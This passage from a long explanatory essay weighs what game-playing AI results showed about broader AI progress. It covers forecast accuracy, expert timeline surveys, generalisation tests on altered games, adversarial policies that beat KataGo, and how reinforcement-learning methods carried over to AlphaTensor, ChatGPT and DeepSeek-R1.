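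Both Atari results come from Ape-X, an agent that DeepMind submitted to a conference in October 2017. Schrittwieser and colleagues compare its scores with MuZero's. Ape-X trained on about 22.8 billion frames per game, more than 100 times as many as DQN. Brundage's curve continued partly because DeepMind was willing to use far more computing power. A forecaster who considered only how quickly the learning rules were improving would probably have guessed too low.

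The forecaster could infer little about the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, from the trend in the median score. When he wrote, scores on that game were already near 75% of the human tester's, and he expected them to keep climbing. In October 2018, ten months too late for his prediction, OpenAI reported an agent that beat the average human score without demonstrations. On Labyrinth, DeepMind improved UNREAL's average from 87% to about 106% during 2017, which was less than he had predicted.

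His StarCraft forecast came true a few weeks before its deadline at the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat two professionals that December, but DeepMind didn't announce the wins until January, so the forecast appeared wrong when the year ended.

One way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.49, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The six forecasts in the table average 0.28. The two that extended a measured trend average 0.10, and the four based mostly on judgement average about 0.37.

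Six forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but Yamashita's success with Go fits the same pattern. Brundage also cites earlier research in which models and numerical extrapolations usually beat experts' intuition about technology. But extrapolation requires years of records of a measure whose meaning hasn't changed. Median Atari scores and Go ranks met this requirement. Transfer between tasks had no comparable record, so Brundage made a looser forecast. He gave a 70% chance of something "really impressive" in 2017, with wide media coverage as one of several sufficient signs.

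### Were experts wrong in the same way about other tasks?

If researchers had been equally overoptimistic about games, language and robotics, their record on games could have been used to correct their other forecasts. Levermore's verdicts can be used to check this. The table divides the 32 tasks by whether the median respondent in the first group gave them at least an even chance of being achieved within five and a half years.

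| | Game-playing tasks achieved | Other tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| At least an even chance | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Less than an even chance | 0 of 3 | 6 of 21 |

The six tasks that AI achieved early included transcribing noisy speech, writing simple Python code, and answering open-ended questions better than an expert with internet access. One concerned games, but the task was to explain a machine's moves to a layman. The missed task in the upper right cell is folding laundry. Levermore concludes that AI advanced faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

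The experts therefore expected some game milestones too early and language milestones too late. Someone who saw in 2021 that StarCraft and Angry Birds were behind schedule, and pushed back all the experts' forecasts to match, would have made the language forecasts less accurate. Games may also have lagged partly because few people worked on them, whereas companies had strong commercial reasons to work on code and question answering.

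Levermore gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21 over all 32 tasks and calls them pretty accurate. The score would have been 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest.

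The experts' forecasts imply that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and Levermore counts ten, so they were nearly right about the total. But their knowledge of which tasks were easier improved their score very little, even allowing for Levermore's simplifications. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, and he thinks his simplifications worsened the experts' score by 5% to 10%. The six tasks that came early account for more than two-thirds of the experts' total error.

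The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and the explanation of moves soon after publishing, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting Agent57 as a success would raise it again, to about 0.24.

Levermore's verdicts stop in February 2023, just before OpenAI released GPT-4. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of his post, he wrote that GPT-4 could probably write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. Survey respondents had given a 50% chance of AI doing this by mid-2023. They put matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition 35 years away, and routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals 50 years away. Levermore marked both as not achieved, but those early-2023 verdicts are too old to rely on now.

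### Dates for high-level machine intelligence

The survey's broadest question was when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the game results had convinced researchers that AI in general was speeding up, the expected date should have moved earlier as the results came in.

Expert forecasts of human-level AI did not move earlier at first. In earlier surveys, the median date for a 50% chance of it was between 2035 and 2050. In a 2016 survey, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the most comparable answer was 2057. AI Impacts found this surprising after so much progress in machine learning, though the 2016 survey also used a stricter definition. Respondents did think the field was speeding up. Two-thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, which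 for the typical respondent meant the previous three years.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a further survey, carried out mainly in September and October 2019, after the successes of AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, Pluribus and the first version of AlphaStar. The 296 researchers in the main sample gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers by the same method, the date was 2058, but for a definition that was harder to satisfy.

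Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for the original definition moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but there is no sign that three years of game victories had led them to forecast earlier dates. Forecasts for some individual tasks did become earlier. The 50% date for a bestselling novel written by AI moved from 2059 to 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may be the reason.

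AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a forecast of 37 years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which gives almost the same date as the 2016 survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

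| Survey | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, when most of the famous game results appeared. It then moved by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. The timing suggests that language models changed researchers' minds more than game results had. But the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, and a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop.

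The second column shows how imprecise these dates are. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date can't logically be later than the first, but in every survey it has been at least 56 years later. In 2016, respondents asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, while those asked about every occupation gave 0.01%. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are easier to interpret than the dates themselves.

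The respondents also aren't a representative sample of the field. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey answered, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. Newer data don't all point to earlier dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence from a panel surveyed in April and May of that year. That forecast uses a different definition and assumes artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100.

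## Controlled tests of whether the skill generalises

Whether a game result should change forecasts for other tasks depends partly on what the program learned. An agent could score well at Breakout because its network tracks how the ball bounces off the paddle, or because it has learned which movements earn points in the particular images this game produces. Both kinds of agent would get the same score in the game they trained on, but only the first would still do well if someone raised the paddle by a few pixels.

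Several groups have tested trained agents on slightly changed versions of their tasks, without further training. An agent that does well on its training examples but badly on similar new ones has overfitted, meaning it has learned details peculiar to the training examples. AlphaGo's value network overfitted by memorising the results of human games, and DeepMind noticed because it had kept other games for testing. Atari researchers usually trained and tested an agent in the same game, so they had no such check.

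### Breakout with the paddle moved

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, changed the layout of Breakout but kept its physics. They trained agents on a standard version with the actor-critic method behind DeepMind's maze agents, then tested them on four altered versions without further training. For comparison they built a Schema Network, which learns separate rules of cause and effect for objects and plans by working backwards from a reward. These are the average scores per game:

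| Version of Breakout | Actor-critic, images only | Actor-critic, objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network coped with every change, but the table is weaker evidence against the actor-critic agents than it looks. Without their scores on standard Breakout, readers can't calculate how much their performance fell. They had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each Atari game, so they may have played poorly even before the changes. The Schema Network also received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in the image.

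A further experiment avoids some of these problems because both kinds of agent trained until they stopped improving. Agents gained a point for hitting a brick in any of six colours and lost a point for hitting one in either of two others. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. An agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed for that side. The actor-critic agents showed no preference. They averaged −3.8 points with images only and 1.6 with labelled objects, compared with 5.8 for the Schema Network.

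### Atari's own game modes

Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty settings. The designers added these to keep players entertained and knew nothing of deep learning, so they could not have chosen the changes to make an agent fail. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN for 50 million frames on the standard versions of four games and tested it on nine variants. The table gives results for six of these variants. Its fourth column is for new agents trained for 50 million frames on the variant itself.

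| Game and change | Standard agent on the standard game | Standard agent on the variant | New agent trained on the variant | Standard agent after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
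| Space Invaders: moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 | 583 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the same plan of going up and avoiding cars works in every version. DQN lost half its score when some cars sped up and slowed down. In heavier traffic it scored 0.2, while repeating the best single action would have scored 5.0. Hero is a less clear case because the standard agent usually got no further than level 3 or 4. Starting at level 5 therefore put it in mazes it had never reached, although that level adds few new rules.

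Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during its training. Its score on a close variant of the game with heavier traffic rose at first, but further training then lowered it, even as the agent kept getting better at the standard game.

Two standard remedies, switching off some of the network's nodes at random during training and penalising large weights, helped somewhat. Together they raised the score in heavier traffic from 0.2 to 5.8 and the score with moving shields from 259 to 456, but lowered the score with invisible bricks from 43 to 31.

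The last column of the table shows a larger benefit. It gives the scores of an agent trained with both remedies on the standard game and then for another 50 million frames on the variant. This agent beat the new agent in all six cases shown. It had twice as much training in total, but in heavier traffic even a new agent trained for 100 million frames scored only 7.5. DQN had evidently learned something useful for the variants, though it needed millions more frames of training to use it.

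A drop in score is hard to interpret when the new version of a game is harder, because a person might also do worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) therefore tests agents on simplified games, or on games with changes that shouldn't matter, such as new colours. The agents trained only on the original games, and people played some of the same variants for comparison. The paper concludes that the agents are not close to human intelligence. An earlier paper on the same set of modified games, *HackAtari* (2024), also reports that agents' scores fell in slightly unfamiliar versions. Agents trained on the modified games learned to master them, so the changes had not made the games unsuitable for this kind of learning.

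### How an agent can memorise mazes

Game modes reveal overfitting but don't show how much variety would prevent it. Measuring that requires a supply of similar tasks, with some kept for testing. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, generated small mazes seen from above, in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The maximum score in every maze was 2.1.

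On the simplest mazes, agents reached the maximum score in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Judged by training scores alone, all four agents would have seemed equally good.

Zhang and colleagues then decided at random whether each object in each training maze was good or bad, so nothing an agent learned in one maze could help in another. Agents still scored 2.0 or more on sets of up to 1,000 of these mazes, which they could only have done by memorising them.

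Researchers working on Atari games had guarded against memorisation by varying the starting point or using sticky actions, which both expose a program that replays a fixed list of moves. In the maze experiments, an overfitted agent still scored highly on its training mazes under either method, because it had learned what to do from many nearby squares. Go-Explore's results with sticky actions therefore rule out replay of a fixed route, but they don't show how well the agent would play a changed version of Montezuma's Revenge.

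Network design also affected how well agents did on new mazes. Small filters like those in DQN's and AlphaZero's networks suit a game where an object has the same value wherever it lies. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, agents with such filters scored 2.0 on new mazes, compared with 1.6 for agents without them. Both types had perfect scores on the training mazes.

### CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels are enough?

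Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the same kind of test on something closer to a commercial video game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wrote CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so there are billions of possible levels. Agents trained for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, then played levels they had never seen. One type of agent used the small network from the 2015 version of DQN, and the other a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels they completed.

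| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels failed about one in 200 of those levels and one in three new ones. A hundred levels is more than most commercial platform games offer, and a person who had completed them all would be unlikely to fail a third of the next hundred. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to nearly close the gap between familiar and new levels, and the smaller network still had a slight gap at 16,000.

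Other tasks needed more training levels. In a version with several coins scattered over larger levels, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and closing the gap took thousands of levels. In random mazes where the agent saw only the squares around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Removing the difference took 128,000 mazes. By that standard, the 1,000 mazes that Dhiman and colleagues used for their first-person agent were few, although their agent did no better with 1,000 mazes than with 100.

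In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 16 games with generated levels, called Procgen. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and some games required as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between performance on those levels and on new ones.

One of the Procgen experiments imitates Atari training. The agent plays the levels in a fixed order, moving to the next when it succeeds and returning to the first when it fails. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

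An Atari game is a fixed sequence of this kind, so a record score could come from skill or from memorising the surroundings. The same ambiguity applies to each of Agent57's scores on 57 games. DQN kept more than half its score in Breakout when the bricks were invisible, so it would be too strong to assume that all of those agents had merely memorised. But a record score does not show that an Atari agent learned a skill that would still work if the game changed, and most of the evidence from tests with altered games is against it.

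The same experiments also offer some support for the optimistic reading of game progress. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new Procgen levels, while the small DQN network almost completely failed to learn. More varied data and bigger models reduced overfitting most, and Ngo credits the same two factors for progress elsewhere. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent that masters CoinRun has therefore shown that it can handle new arrangements of familiar obstacles, which is an easier test than a change to the game's rules or appearance.

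### Beating KataGo without playing well

Self-play might protect Go programs from this problem. It produces millions of different games, so a strong program has to judge positions it has never seen, and it trains the program against an opponent that is learning to exploit its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this protection is sufficient by training opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that the public could download.

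The adversary learns much as AlphaZero does, with two main differences. It plays every game against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and when it searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network about any position but can't see its weights. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, it first played early versions from KataGo's training, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more before each move.

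The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for the area. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

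They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. It exploited a real misjudgement:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped, but not enough to make KataGo safe.

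In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary steers KataGo into connecting its stones in a large ring, then takes the points around the ring until it can capture the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring. A human player would see the danger and avoid it.

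Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it. The network's 25th layer produced similar outputs for both, but a few groups of nodes in the 26th responded very differently. Retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same nodes. These results locate the error fairly precisely but don't explain why the network makes it.

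The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle of wins. The adversary's 95.7% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 points, so on these results it should be rated far above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it should be rated higher still.

### A person repeats the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to trap KataGo without a computer's help. On the public server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that should let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the same method against several leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

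The adversary did not transfer nearly as well, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its exact moves depended on how KataGo replied, while Pelrine had understood the idea and could adapt it. The altered Atari games showed the same difference between a person and a trained agent, except that here the agent is the attacker.

Another program of KataGo's type has such a weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero when the copy did not search, and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

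### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's results got steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo running 32 simulations per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to stop one opponent without learning to judge rings correctly in general. But the repair meant that the attack needed more computation, and the researchers thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make the attack impractical.

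Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, set a modest goal for a repaired program: it should not make mistakes that people can easily correct, or lose reliably to an adversary trained with little compute. They considered Go an unusually favourable case because programs play far above human level on average and the game rewards robust play. One of their three strategies replaced KataGo's filter-based network with a transformer to test whether the filters caused the weakness.

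The defences only partly worked. One defended program withstood the original adversary but lost to a retrained adversary that used a slight variant of the old strategy. The retraining took 8% of the computation used for the defence. If attacking takes so much less computation than defending, repairing each weakness as someone finds it may never produce a secure program.

### How much the failures count against the programs

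One well-supported objection to the Atari and maze experiments is that the agents' training had too little variety. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that deep reinforcement learning generalises well in simulated tasks once the training data are diverse enough, though it found more overfitting when agents received natural images. The point-goal navigation agent that trained in many scanned buildings also reached 98% of its targets in unfamiliar buildings. Overfitting is therefore avoidable. But someone has to supply the variety, and it is easier to write a program that generates 10,000 new versions of a platform game than one that does the same for nursing or plumbing tasks.

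Varied training is a less convincing answer in Go. KataGo had trained on an enormous range of positions, but it had not learned from self-play to judge the kind of ring that the adversary aims for, because good players rarely build one.

Defenders of the Go programs can also point out that the programs are as strong as before against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found this weakness. Finding it took a purpose-built program and thousands of days of processor time. KataGo's average strength is what matters to someone analysing a game between two professionals, but its weakest point is a better guide where somebody gains by making the program fail. There was an early sign of this in OpenAI Five's public games, when one team beat it ten times in a row.

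People have blind spots too. Zhang and colleagues mention a bicycle built so that turning the handlebars left steers the wheel right. This one change leaves experienced riders unable to ride, and relearning can take months. But riders notice at once that something is wrong, and they can slow down or get off. KataGo's network did not change during the experiments, so it kept losing to the same trick.

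The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, though, because nobody can hold a human professional's play fixed and train an opponent against it for millions of games. Such an opponent might find unsuspected human weaknesses. The experiments do show that KataGo has a weakness that people don't share and can learn to exploit.

KataGo is therefore superhuman in the sense that it wins almost every game against people who are trying to play good Go, but it judges some positions worse than a person does. A match against a champion tests only whether it can win such games, since a champion who has never heard of the ring attack has no reason to try it. The same caution applies to AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's records, although one program's weaknesses can't be inferred from another's.

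Altered games test the generality of the training method separately from that of the trained agent. Actor-critic and Q-learning agents could usually learn a changed game if they trained on it, as a general method should allow, but they often couldn't play it without that training. The amount of new experience an agent needs can be measured, and the AI researcher François Chollet makes this kind of efficiency central to his definition of intelligence. DQN needed tens of millions of frames to learn the harder versions of Freeway, while a person who can already play one version would probably need a few minutes.

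## What became of the methods, and how general models play games

DQN's training method was more general than the agents it produced. Developments since 2020 allow a larger test of this distinction between methods and agents. Observers had already made their claims about the game results, so they could not have fitted them to later events. If the methods were general, researchers should have found uses for them outside games. The same methods should also account for a good part of wider AI progress if the game results predicted it.

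### AlphaZero's descendants outside games

In 2022 Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. Applying his method twice reduces the number of multiplications needed for two 4-by-4 matrices from 64 to 49.

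AlphaTensor treats the search for such tricks as a one-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records what the algorithm still has to compute. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication, subtracts its contribution from the array and loses a point. The game ends when the array contains only zeros, so a shorter game corresponds to a faster algorithm. A network guides a tree search, as in AlphaZero.

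AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices in 47 steps, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the record for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 steps to 76. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat its record for 5-by-5 matrices by one step.

AlphaDev, which DeepMind presented in 2023, plays a similar game in which each move adds one low-level computer instruction to a sorting program. The reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, soon got the language model GPT-4 to suggest one of the same optimizations by prompting it.

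Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, calls a third program, AlphaProof, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026). AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A language model first turned about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof then trained by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it and a geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind claims a silver-medal performance, although VietNamNet's anniversary article, *10 năm AlphaGo*, credits AlphaProof with gold.

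AlphaZero's method worked outside games, but in each case researchers had found a problem they could turn into a game, with exact rules and automatic scoring. For proofs, Lean checks whether each one is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game.

Systems built on general language models have since outperformed two of these programs at their own tasks. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini model, called Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Hassabis describes its approach as inspired by AlphaGo but doesn't explain which parts it shares. The same year DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for that case. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic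 test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move. Both generate and test candidates, but the similarity is loose because AlphaEvolve has no self-play, value network or tree of moves.

AlphaFold 2, which won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, resembles AlphaGo even less. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. It learned from the known structures of roughly 170,000 proteins and from comparisons between related chains in different species. It used no reinforcement learning, self-play or tree search. Hassabis writes that AlphaGo showed the technology was ready for scientific problems, and the match probably brought the laboratory confidence, staff and money. But AlphaFold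 2's success is evidence for deep learning on large sets of solved examples, which AlphaGo also used, rather than for those three methods, which AlphaGo Zero kept.

Hassabis acknowledges that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized" and that deeper breakthroughs will need general systems. The Alpha programs look more like the many separate tools that the economist Robin Hanson predicted.

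### From Atari agents to ChatGPT

The line from game agents to language models is more direct, and it runs through training rules instead of search. OpenAI Five learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that OpenAI had published in 2017. Like the actor-critic rule in the maze experiments, it makes an action more likely if its advantage, A, is positive. It also limits the size of each change. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, training increases

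min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30. Training gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.36 in that round, so one lucky game can't overturn the policy.

Language models also needed a source of reward, since a conversation has no score. The method for supplying one also came from work on Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on its predictions. The researchers tested this on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

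In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The model's actions were words or parts of words instead of joystick moves. Human raters ranked its answers, a reward network learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the model to produce answers that the network scored highly. The researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, much as DeepMind had penalised AlphaStar for straying from human play. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in much the same way.

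This method clearly moved from games to one of the most widely used products in AI, but its contribution there was fairly narrow. The training made it easier to use knowledge that GPT-3 already had.

### Where the breadth came from

In 2020, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 to predict the next word in about 300 billion words and word fragments of text. The model could then translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in the prompt, without separate training on those tasks. This made it general in a way that DQN and AlphaZero were not, and its training used no reinforcement learning.

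At about the same time, DeepMind was trying to build general agents by training them on games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its researchers trained agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated 3D worlds. The agents could play some new games without further training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But all the games took place in similar worlds and had goals based on the positions of players and objects, and agents that mastered them still couldn't answer questions or write sentences.

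A year later DeepMind's Gato used one network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, conversing and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It was general across the tasks it had seen in training. Gato learned the games by imitating recordings, mostly from specialised agents that DeepMind had already trained by reinforcement learning, itself a general method.

Ngo's lesson that simple learning rules improve greatly with more data and computation has proved right. The game results were evidence for it, though image recognition had provided evidence earlier. Someone who expected in 2018 that AI would become broad through ever more varied games would have been wrong about the route.

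VietNamNet quotes Chris Maddison, an early member of the AlphaGo team who is now at the University of Toronto, as saying that today's language models differ from AlphaGo in some respects but use the same core technology, which the article identifies as neural networks. Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus and now works at OpenAI, takes AlphaGo as proof that such networks can have better intuition than people. Like ChatGPT, the original AlphaGo was trained first to imitate people and then through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero later learned Go without the imitation stage, but no leading language model has eliminated it.

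### Reinforcement learning returns in DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning became more important to language models when laboratories began training them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in 2024 but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025.

DeepSeek began with a model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and each solution i received a reward r, mainly for reaching the right answer. The advantage of a solution was its reward relative to the rest of its group:

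advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose two of eight solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within PPO's limits. Comparing solutions with each other removes the need for a critic network.

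DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, in this way alone. Its score on a set of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check its work, although no one had shown it examples of this.

These results somewhat resemble AlphaGo Zero's, but R1-Zero did not start from random play. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An untrained network would practically never write a correct solution to a competition problem by chance, so it would be stuck, as DQN was in Montezuma's Revenge. After training on text, the model was already right about one time in six. By DeepSeek's figures, the reinforcement learning that produced R1 took about 5% as much processor time as the training on text.

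Researchers disagree about how much the reinforcement learning added. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia replied in *ProRL* the same year that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model never found.

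### Why tree search did not carry over

DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's search method, Monte Carlo tree search. Its researchers had the model split solutions into smaller steps, searched through possible continuations, and used a value model to judge partial solutions. They list this among their unsuccessful attempts and give two main reasons. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, and when they capped the number of continuations at each step, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train. It guides every step of the search, so its errors worsen the solutions it should learn from. They concluded that search could help a finished model answer questions if a good value model was available, but that improving a model through its own search, as AlphaZero does, remained very difficult.

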